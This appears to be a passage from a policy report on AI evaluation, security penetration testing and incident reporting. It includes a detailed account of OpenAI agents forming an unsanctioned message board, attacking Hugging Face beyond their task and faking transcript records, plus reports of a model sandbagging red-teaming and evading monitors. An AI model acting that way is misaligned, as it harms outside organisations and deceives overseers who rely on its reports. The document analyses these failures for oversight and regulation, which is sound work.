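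Believing that a situation is fake also does not excuse a model's misbehaviour. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of the environment were simulated, and then went beyond their assignment. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it believes nothing is real will do harm when it is mistaken. When a model misbehaves in an artificial scenario, evaluators should therefore build a more realistic version, which may confirm the problem or show that the artificial scenario caused it.

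### How much a clean result can justify

One argument against taking any comfort from clean behavioural test results is that such tests can reveal misalignment but never rule it out. A trustworthy model and a model faking trustworthiness will both pass, and adding tests doesn't separate them if the second model recognises the new ones too. Evaluators also can't stage the situation that matters most, in which a model could do irreversible harm and nobody could stop it, because giving a model that chance would be unacceptably dangerous. A capable model could wait for an opportunity that no safe test can imitate.

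The way models are trained strengthens this argument. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises a paper from July 2026 which found that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more inclined to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour could therefore keep falling only because models are getting better at pleasing graders. When OpenAI tells Astra to underperform without being caught, the model can apparently evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag, but it means a clean monitoring record can't rule out sandbagging.

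The argument is weaker than it seems, because a model that fakes good behaviour in every test has to recognise every test. It would have to recognise replayed office work as well as staged dilemmas, keep that recognition out of its written reasoning, and either avoid detection by internal probes or behave well even when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. Each additional kind of test makes the deception harder to sustain.

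Astra tried to get round warnings in 19% of runs and attacked outside software in AISI's simulations, which a model successfully faking obedience in every test wouldn't do. It might still fake obedience selectively, for instance by hiding only its more serious intentions. The LessWrong critique suggests that Astra may decide not to mention its awareness. Transcripts can't refute this, since the theory predicts silence, but evidence from the model's internals could count for or against it.

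Evaluators can also test their methods on models known to be misaligned. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company overtly and found that its pre-release audits could catch them. This is a positive control, though only for sabotage the model makes little effort to hide. A model trained to sabotage covertly and to recognise audits would be a harder and more relevant control.

The evidence supports a fairly confident claim that Astra oversteps its instructions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on work like that done by OpenAI's own staff. The evidence that Astra has no hidden goals is weak, because nearly all the tests rely on behaviour or written reasoning, and Apollo, which specialises in detecting such goals, declined to draw a conclusion from its results. A developer that wants to rule out hidden goals more confidently should give outside evaluators more than three days and let them examine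 the model's activations.

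## Penetration testing the developer's security

A stolen model runs without the developer's safeguards, so a developer that relies on those safeguards also relies on its computer security. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

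An intruder could also alter the model rather than steal it, for example by tampering with its training data. The developer might then keep selling the altered model and using it for its own research. RAND's report covers only theft, so a developer that follows it closely may still be vulnerable to tampering.

Companies ran penetration tests on their networks long before frontier models existed, and most of the procedure carries over unchanged.

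### From rules of engagement to retest

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any attack, the client and the testers agree on written rules of engagement. These list the systems the testers may attack, the systems and methods that are off limits, the hours of work, the emergency contacts, and how the testers will store and delete the data they collect. The rules also authorise acts that company policy would otherwise forbid.

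If another company owns part of the network, it usually has to consent to the penetration test in writing. An AI developer that rents its computing therefore needs the cloud provider's agreement, or the test may not cover the machines that hold the model's weights.

In the discovery phase, testers gather information about the network, the software and the staff, then compare what they find with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. Scanning programs do much of this faster than people, but people can spot new or obscure flaws that the programs miss.

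In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the flaws they have found. A single flaw seldom gives them all the access they need, so they look for combinations. Each success may give them a little more access, which they use to look around again and plan the next step. The rules can require them to stop just before they would do damage. For model weights, it is sensible to stop once the testers have proved they could have removed them. The developer can store a worthless file of the same size under the same protection and ask the testers to take that instead.

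Reporting runs alongside the other phases. Testers log every action and its time so that the client can tell the test from a real attack. They report a critical flaw without waiting for the final report. If they find a real intruder, NIST recommends that they stop testing the affected systems while the client responds.

The final report lists the flaws, rates their severity and recommends repairs. It should also identify root causes. If testers got in through a server that lacked the latest updates, the client can update it in minutes, but another server will soon fall out of date unless the client also fixes its update process. After the repairs, the testers try the original attack again, along with variations on it.

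### Choices that change what a test can find

The scope of a penetration test matters most, because real attackers aren't bound by it. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. A test confined to company machines would have missed the flaw, but testing employees' own devices raises questions about privacy and consent.

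The scope of a test also includes what the testers try to steal. Weights are a file, so testers can prove that they reached them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods and know-how behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can give away one of these secrets in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A test that finds no way to reach the weights may therefore reveal little about how safe those secrets are.

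The client next decides how much to tell the testers. Testers who imitate an outsider may receive only a range of network addresses. This is realistic for an attacker with little time, but the testers may spend much of a short contract learning what a patient attacker could have found out over months. Giving them designs, code or an employee's account lets them test more of the system, but, as in red-teaming, the time they take is then a poor guide to how long an outsider would need. If one team will test from both outside and inside, NIST advises starting from outside, before the team learns things an outsider wouldn't know.

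Another choice is whether to warn the defenders. An announced test is cheaper and less risky, and companies use it more often. However, staff sometimes tighten settings beforehand and restore the old ones afterwards. An unannounced test gives a better picture of normal security and shows whether anybody notices the intruders. It also takes longer, because the testers have to avoid detection, and it finds fewer flaws. Senior management must know about it, and somebody has to be able to stop the security team from reporting the staged attack to outside authorities.

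A test that leaves out staff and buildings is simpler, but it can't support any claim about attackers who deceive an employee or walk in through a side door. If the client includes them, the guards need a way to verify that someone they catch is a tester. NIST also warns against using the results to single out individuals. Whatever the client allows, a hired team can't realistically try some of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND lists, such as extortion, armed break-in and military takeover.

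Penetration testers can attack live systems or copies of them. An attack on live systems may interrupt the service, expose customers' data or, at an AI developer, disrupt a training run that has been going for weeks. Copies are safer, but they usually differ from the live systems in some settings, so testers can miss a flaw that exists only in the live version. For an AI developer, it seems reasonable to test the controls around the model weights on live systems and to use copies for steps that could cause a crash.

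### Scans, bounties and certificates

Suppliers sometimes sell cheaper services, such as vulnerability scans, as penetration testing. In a scan, a program checks machines for known flaws and lists the ones that may be present. Many of these turn out to be false alarms, and a scan doesn't show whether an intruder could use the real ones to gain useful access. A penetration tester exploits the flaw, which shows that it is real and what access it gives an intruder. Scans are cheap, so they are still worth running often.

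In a bug bounty, a company pays members of the public who report flaws. As with bounties for jailbreaks, the company has little control over who takes part or how hard they try. Participants can usually attack only systems reachable from the internet.

A certification audit compares a company's documents, settings and records with a standard. It can show that a rule exists without showing that the rule keeps anyone out, and a client who receives a certificate instead of a test report may not know whether anyone tried to break in. However, NIST considers such examinations more likely than penetration tests to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration, partly because testers run out of time. It recommends combining the two.

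### What the EU Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits its signatories to protecting their models and the physical infrastructure that holds them until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing. AISI found that open-weight models caught up with closed ones in cyber ability within four to seven months, which suggests that some models could qualify for the exemption less than a year after release. The commitment has no rule for a model that is behind open-weight models in one area and ahead of them in another.

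Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. States are therefore covered only if the company expects them to attack, but the developer of a leading model would have trouble arguing that no state is interested in it.

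Appendix 4.5 describes how signatories check that they meet the goal, and much of it is conditional:

- Regular security reviews by outsiders are necessary only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and only as appropriate to the risk.
- The company should use frequent red-teaming to test access to its networks and buildings, again as appropriate. The red team can be its own staff.
- It should run a bug bounty for its public-facing systems, with the same qualification.
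- Periodic integrity tests of personnel, which check whether employees resist the temptation to break security rules, have no such qualification.

The appendix also calls for a secure channel for outsiders to report flaws, software that detects intruders on all networks and devices, and a team to respond to its alerts. A signatory can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify doing so to the AI Office.

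The Code doesn't set a minimum number of tests, a duration or a budget. A company with a good security team could apparently comply without letting an outsider attack its network. The AI Office can at least see what the company has chosen, because the model report must state its security goal, describe the measures and explain how they meet the goal. The report must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. Anyone judging a signatory's security should first check whether the tests imitated the attackers named in the goal.

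### Which attackers a test can speak for

RAND defined five security levels for model weights after interviewing 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. Each level corresponds to a more capable group of attackers and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal review at least once a year |
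| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm; bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration tests, including of buildings; an elite, well-funded outside team with code, designs and employee credentials |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Continuing research into attacks on the weights; repeated attempts to remove them; testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
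| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for unknown flaws in crucial software |

RAND's security levels help show how far a test result extends. A company that has commissioned an ordinary outside penetration test and run a bug bounty has done the testing that belongs to SL2. That testing supports a claim of security against opportunistic attackers but not against insiders, whom RAND leaves out of SL2 even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

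More capable attackers can also use different kinds of attack. RAND judged that eight of its 38 ways to steal weights were probably infeasible for the three weaker groups but feasible for states. A team that faithfully imitates a criminal gang won't try those eight, so even if the developer stops every attack in the test, its defenses against them remain untested.

RAND's experts agreed on much of what the lower security levels need, but not on how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A commercial test can't settle the disagreement, because no company can hire a team with a state's budget and stock of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

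This problem has a partial solution. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer as if all the others had already failed, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system. The client can therefore give testers the access that a state might have gained with rare tools. The test then shows how far a state could get from that position, but not how likely it is to reach it.

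Limits on how fast data can leave are also easier to test than most defences. RAND gives the example of a server that holds the weights and lets out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a terabyte of weights at that speed would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work. Copying a tenth would take about 28 years. Testers can look for any route that exceeds the limit. If they find none, their conclusion depends partly on arithmetic and less on how inventive they were.

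### How regulators test banks

Financial regulators have gone further than AI regulators in making companies undergo realistic attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires "threat-led" penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers that intelligence suggests would target the firm. The European Central Bank (ECB) notes that the Act has applied since January 2025 and covers the firms that authorities identify for testing. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the ECB has adopted TIBER-EU, an existing European framework, for the large banks it supervises.

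*DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full* summarises the timetable. A designated firm undergoes a test at least every three years, although the ECB can change the frequency for its banks. The attackers work on live systems for at least 12 weeks and deliver their report within four weeks of finishing. Within ten weeks, the defenders go through the attack with the attackers to learn what they missed, and write their own report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) also covers when a firm may use internal testers, how it must fix what testers find, and how authorities recognise one another's tests.

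Britain has a similar scheme called CBEST, which three financial regulators run. Bank of England material from 2023 shows that it assesses both whether testers can get in and how well firms detect and respond to attacks. The regulators publish common findings for the whole industry, most recently in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, released in January 2026. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the regulators again found gaps in basic defences, including slow software updates and weak control over who can log in.

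That finding suggests that tests alone do not make a company secure. Some of the world's most closely regulated firms still have trouble with basic security. An AI developer should probably fix whatever a cheap scan can find before it pays an elite team to find the same things.

The bank rules would still be a useful model for AI. Twelve weeks is about 60 business days, three times the period that the Code gives as an example for evaluating a model. The duty to test live systems also stops a firm from choosing an easy target. Anonymous findings would transfer badly, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a finding described. A three-year cycle would also be far too slow for companies that release several models a year, each of which may be more tempting to steal than the last.

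### What developers disclose

No frontier developer appears to have published a full penetration test report, and the public learns almost nothing about these tests. Developers do disclose some attacks and incidents. For example, OpenAI's *Security* news page includes a post on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and another on a campaign to imitate its models by distillation, which means training another model on their answers.

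Outsiders also have to guess how secure the companies are. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimates current practice but notes that it is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker adds that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer. RAND's benchmark for SL2, the second of its five security levels, allows weights only on servers. If the speaker is right, a company where this happens falls short of SL2, however good the rest of its security is.

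Some of this secrecy is justified. A test report describes the network, its weak points and the ways to reach them, and NIST compares such information in an adversary's hands to a blueprint. But without helping anyone break in, a developer could publish the date and length of the test, the kind of attacker the team imitated, the starting access, whether the testers reached their target, how long the defenders took to notice, and how many serious flaws remain unfixed. Customers and governments would learn more from these details than from a statement that the company tests its security regularly.

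### Test environments and models as insiders

Evaluators run dangerous tests in sandboxes, isolated environments that are supposed to keep a model away from the internet and other computers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a cybersecurity evaluation, so developers now have a strong reason to penetration-test the sandbox itself. Testers start inside it, with the same tools as the model, and try to reach the internet, the scoring program or the company's other machines. Ideally they do this before the evaluation begins and again whenever somebody adds a tool or opens a connection.

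The Code goes further and lists models among the possible insider threats. It asks signatories to guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company, for example by using sandboxes, and against a model sabotaging the company's work, for example by checking training data.

RAND's SL3 includes insider tests, in which outside testers get an employee's credentials and see how far they can go. A developer can likewise give testers the account, permissions and tools of one of its coding agents. The testers should also check controls that assume human colleagues. For example, RAND wants at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. If a company lets agents do the approving, two copies of one model may make the same mistake or share the same bad intention, so they offer little more protection than one reviewer.

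Human testers may underestimate what an agent could do with the same account, since an agent can work all night and run as many copies at once. A developer can also have its model attack the sandbox, but a failure to break out is evidence of security only to the extent that the model made a real effort. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

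### How long a result lasts

A penetration test assesses a developer's security only at the time of the test. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical-severity software flaws reported over a decade, or about eight a day. Most affect programs that a given developer doesn't use, but a single flaw in a program it does use can open a path that was closed during the test.

AI makes penetration test results go out of date even sooner, because attackers can improve while the network stays the same. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, the Zero Energy test described earlier. If that network had belonged to a real company, the company would have passed a test with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and failed one with GPT-6 Astra two months later. The simulation had no security team watching,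 but Astra has also exploited previously unknown flaws in real software.

When RAND defined its security levels in 2024, it assumed that mainly states have a large supply of unknown flaws. If criminals can now find such flaws with a model, some of them are more capable than RAND assumed, and a system that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers that SL3 describes. RAND cautioned that its estimates could change substantially over time.

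NIST's guide suggests that one penetration test a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between, because the tests are costly and risky. That advice looks out of date for a frontier developer. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between yearly tests and about 200-fold over the banks' three-year testing cycle. It makes more sense to retest whenever attackers gain access to a model that is markedly better at hacking, and after any large change to the network.

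Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search for flaws continuously, which makes testing routine rather than occasional. "We're going to be doing this forever", one security professional says in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026).

### What a client can claim afterwards

Suppose a report records that in March a team of three, starting from an ordinary employee's account, took the planted file after 19 days, and that the security team noticed them on day 22. The client now knows that an employee's account offered a path to the weights, and that the defenders were three days too late to stop a thief. Once the client has fixed the weakness and a retest has confirmed the fix, it can claim that this path is closed. It still doesn't know whether other paths exist, though comparing the findings of two independent teams would give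 a rough idea.

Suppose instead that the team had failed. If the campaign counts as a single trial, as in the earlier calculation for red teams, the result is compatible with up to a 95% chance that another such team would succeed. After three failed campaigns, the chance could still be as high as 63%. The same figures apply to detection, so a security team that has caught three test intrusions out of three could still be missing more than half. With so few trials, most of the value of a clean result is in the testers' log. The result is decent evidence that the developer can resist attackers of similar skill if the log shows expert attempts on every route to the weights, but it is worth very little if the team spent most of its time on the company's website.

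Neither outcome justifies a claim that the company could resist a state, unless the testers started with the access a state might gain. Even then, the claim covers only what happens after an attacker has that access. The outcomes also don't show how the model itself would behave. A sandbox that held against human testers is evidence that it can contain an attacker of their ability, but not that the model wouldn't try to get out.

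## Reporting incidents and learning from them

Evaluators, red teams and penetration testers choose the conditions of their tests, whereas incident reports describe what happened in conditions nobody chose, or in a test that went wrong in a way its designers hadn't planned. Reports can reveal dangers no tester imagined, but only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed it, recognised what it was and told others.

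### From detection to a shared lesson

A developer can detect an incident through its own monitoring, but victims sometimes notice first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to check sources beyond their own logs, such as media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

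The developer then decides whether the event meets the legal definition of a serious incident. It has an interest in the answer and is often the only party with the facts. When it decides not to report, it should write down its reasons so that a regulator or auditor can check the decision.

Early reports are often incomplete, so the Code spreads reporting over time. Signatories send an initial report with the basic facts, update it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also have to analyse the root cause. California requires much less. Its reporting form, as set out in the section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. State officials could therefore receive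 a complete report without learning why the incident happened. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Finding the cause of an incident is harder for a model than for most software, because the investigator has to explain why the model tried to do something as well as how it managed to. If a company only closes the network connection that an agent used, the next agent may look for another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, outsiders would carry out these investigations or at least review them.

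After correcting the fault and testing the repair, the developer can share what it learned, which can help other companies find incidents they missed. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a Californian hearing on 10 August, records Kyla Guru of Anthropic testifying that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which somebody had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet and the models had got into the systems of real organisations.

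### What companies must report, and when

The EU Code sets deadlines by type of harm. Each deadline runs from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Each American state law uses one definition and one main deadline.

| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
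| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours; less for imminent danger |

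The Code allows more time to report a death than a failure in critical infrastructure, such as a power cut, presumably because such a failure can spread while authorities wait for the report. California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority can respond to the danger, such as the police, and its 15-day report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

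- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

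The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the length of the deadline, because an event outside the definition has no deadline. For example, a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody would probably be the most important security event of the year. A signatory would have to report it to the EU's AI Office within five days, but the theft alone wouldn't oblige the company to tell California, even though a thief could use the model to hurt people for years afterwards.

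### Near misses and events inside the company

None of these rules requires developers to report near misses in general. California's deception clause comes closest, because it applies even if no one was hurt. Under the Code, a signatory includes data on related near misses when it reports a serious incident, so the AI Office learns about those near misses after the harm has occurred.

California and the EU have different rules for events inside the company. California's law covers them if they meet its definition of an incident, which is why its reporting form includes a question about internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company could write an accurate summary without describing any events. The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the market, so it is doubtful how far they apply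 to a research model used only inside the company.

Aviation provides an example of a scheme for reporting near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to the rest of the industry.

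The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

AI developers could copy aviation's separation between the body that collects reports and the body that punishes. Removing names from reports would work less well in such a small industry. Pilots report to protect their licences, while AI companies worry about lawsuits, customers and investors, which a regulator's promise of leniency would only partly address. A broad duty to report could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports, since models often cheat on tests. A narrower rule might cover any event in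 which a model reaches a system that its developer had tried to keep it out of, whether or not the model does damage there.

### What reports add to tests

Real attackers don't have to follow a red team's plan. Guru told the Californian committee that in September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, with tools that anyone could obtain. A capability evaluation might have shown that the model could carry out each step, but the incident showed that a real group had combined the steps, chosen victims and attacked them, which evaluators usually have to assume in a threat scenario.

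Reports also cover periods longer than any test. An evaluator with three weeks can't observe what happens to a person who confides in a chatbot for a year, or to a company whose staff gradually stop checking an agent's work.

Incident reports can also reveal failures that few evaluators would think to test for. In Anthropic's three cases, the organisations that the models broke into had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the exercise, and the prompt had told the models that they had no internet access. Evaluators who use fictional company names in cyber exercises now know to check whether the companies exist.

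### What a count of incidents leaves out

An empty register is weak evidence of safety if people report only some incidents. Suppose a company has three incidents in a year, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of being reported. The chance that the register stays empty is (2/3)³, or about 30%. Companies that look less carefully for incidents may also report fewer, so the developer with the best monitoring can have the most incidents on record.

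Vague definitions add to the problem. Lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether a deceptive model shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk, and a company can choose the interpretation that doesn't require it to report.

Causation is also difficult to establish, especially for misuse. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the committee that it would be very hard to identify which cyberattacks came from a frontier model. At the same hearing, Guru described break-ins at roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota on a single night in July, with no known AI involvement. Including every suspected case in a register would probably add many attacks like these, while requiring proof would leave out attacks whose perpetrators hid the model they used.

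Even an accurate count of incidents doesn't give a rate unless someone also counts uses. If incidents double while use triples, incidents per use fall by a third. Airlines can divide accidents by flights or hours flown, but AI companies seldom publish comparable totals. An exception is Anthropic's log review, which found three cases in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. That figure may understate the risk, because a model could get out only in runs with an open internet connection, and the rate among those could be far higher.

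Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect cases mainly from news reports. They are useful for finding kinds of failure that a test plan has overlooked, but they are a poor guide to how often incidents occur. The number of entries depends on what journalists find interesting, and journalists rarely hear about events inside a developer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

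The most thorough public account of the July attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's account is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' is 91.

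On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises described earlier. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and their instructions allowed them to attack each target only through one specified flaw. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that they unintentionally made 30% to 40% of the targets impossible to beat that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents, and one set up an unsanctioned message board.

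Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July and ended when the company cut off their access on 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, with its cyber filters switched off for the evaluation.

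The agents had already worked out the hidden strings that they were supposed to retrieve. They broke into Hugging Face apparently to look for clues about how the scoring worked, on the assumption that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the strings. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

Hugging Face thought the intruders wanted the answers to the test. METR's explanation is probably better because METR had over a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The difference matters for prevention. Since the agents already had the answers, hiding the answers more carefully would have done little, but removing the impossible tasks might have helped a lot.

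By contrast, OpenAI's John Lindsay emphasized to the Californian committee that three unusual conditions had coincided: the improvised channel between agents, a highly persistent internal model, and tests running with reduced safeguards. He said these conditions weren't representative of normal use. That is true of the products customers use, but developers routinely switch off safeguards to measure dangerous capabilities, and they will keep building more persistent models, so at least two of the three conditions will recur.

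#### Which tests could have shown the danger

A stress test could have revealed that the agents were willing to attack a system outside their assignment. In the test with a planted service, which OpenAI built after the event, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of runs. At that rate, five runs would have had a 98% chance of catching the behaviour. This slightly overstates the chance that an earlier test would have caught it, because OpenAI designed its test with the attack in mind and most of the agents in the actual attack ran on a different model.

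A penetration test from inside the test environment might have found the channel between agents, because the agents needed only ordinary permissions to start using it. Someone checking the exercises beforehand could also have noticed that many were impossible.

No standard test would have shown how the agents behaved as a group, because an evaluator who tests one agent at a time can't observe this. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the result. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the shared project and were inclined to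 help their peers. The agents that joined the attack were a small minority of all those OpenAI had launched but a large majority of those that found the board and stayed, so the participation rate depends heavily on which agents are counted.

But OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI also says a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the board on 26 June, nearly two weeks before the evaluation started. An aviation-style scheme would collect near misses like these. If OpenAI had shared them, Hugging Face might not have known how to respond, but other developers could have checked their own test environments two months sooner.

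#### What the outside investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

METR got considerably better evidence on its later visits. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents saw the board and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, whatever they did next. To test whether this set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

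The investigation covered only dates set by OpenAI and seven questions the two sides had agreed in advance. This excluded the message boards in earlier training and the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether the planned repairs would be adequate. They also didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, which METR thinks is one of the main questions a root-cause investigation should answer. They couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it.

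The records may contain gaps. At least a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of commands. Every fake METR found was a small and obvious trial, apparently aimed at the scoring program rather than at people, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attacking agents had run on, to analyse them. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Investigators in a similar position could check the analysis with another developer's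 model, although that would mean letting a competitor's model read the transcripts.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by the findings. Readers should take this pressure into account, particularly when judging the report's tone and emphasis.

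A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong copy of the report, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The Board doesn't need an airline's invitation and decides for itself what to publish. An AI investigator with similar powers could have followed the evidence past 13 July.

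#### Which reporting duties applied

California law apparently didn't require anyone to report the attack. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a senior official at Cal OES, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The attack injured nobody and didn't cause a billion dollars of damage, so it falls outside three of the four definitions of a reportable incident.

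It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The agents did fake some records, and ExploitGym is designed to test hacking ability, not to elicit deception. But the fakes were small trials meant to fool a scoring program, and someone would have to show that they demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow's answer may well be right, but it came 16 days before METR published its findings on tampering, and the question deserved to be reconsidered after that.

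New York's and Illinois's laws hadn't taken effect. The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, arguably did apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the attack, because the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. It's less clear whether the Code applied to the internal model's role. The Code doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed one.

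OpenAI announced the attack voluntarily on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. That was sooner than California law would have required if it had applied, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have made a difference, but a broader definition of a reportable incident that covered the events of May and June might have helped.

### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but the public has so far learned almost nothing about incidents from it. Cal OES has opened a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, according to its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived. Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number.

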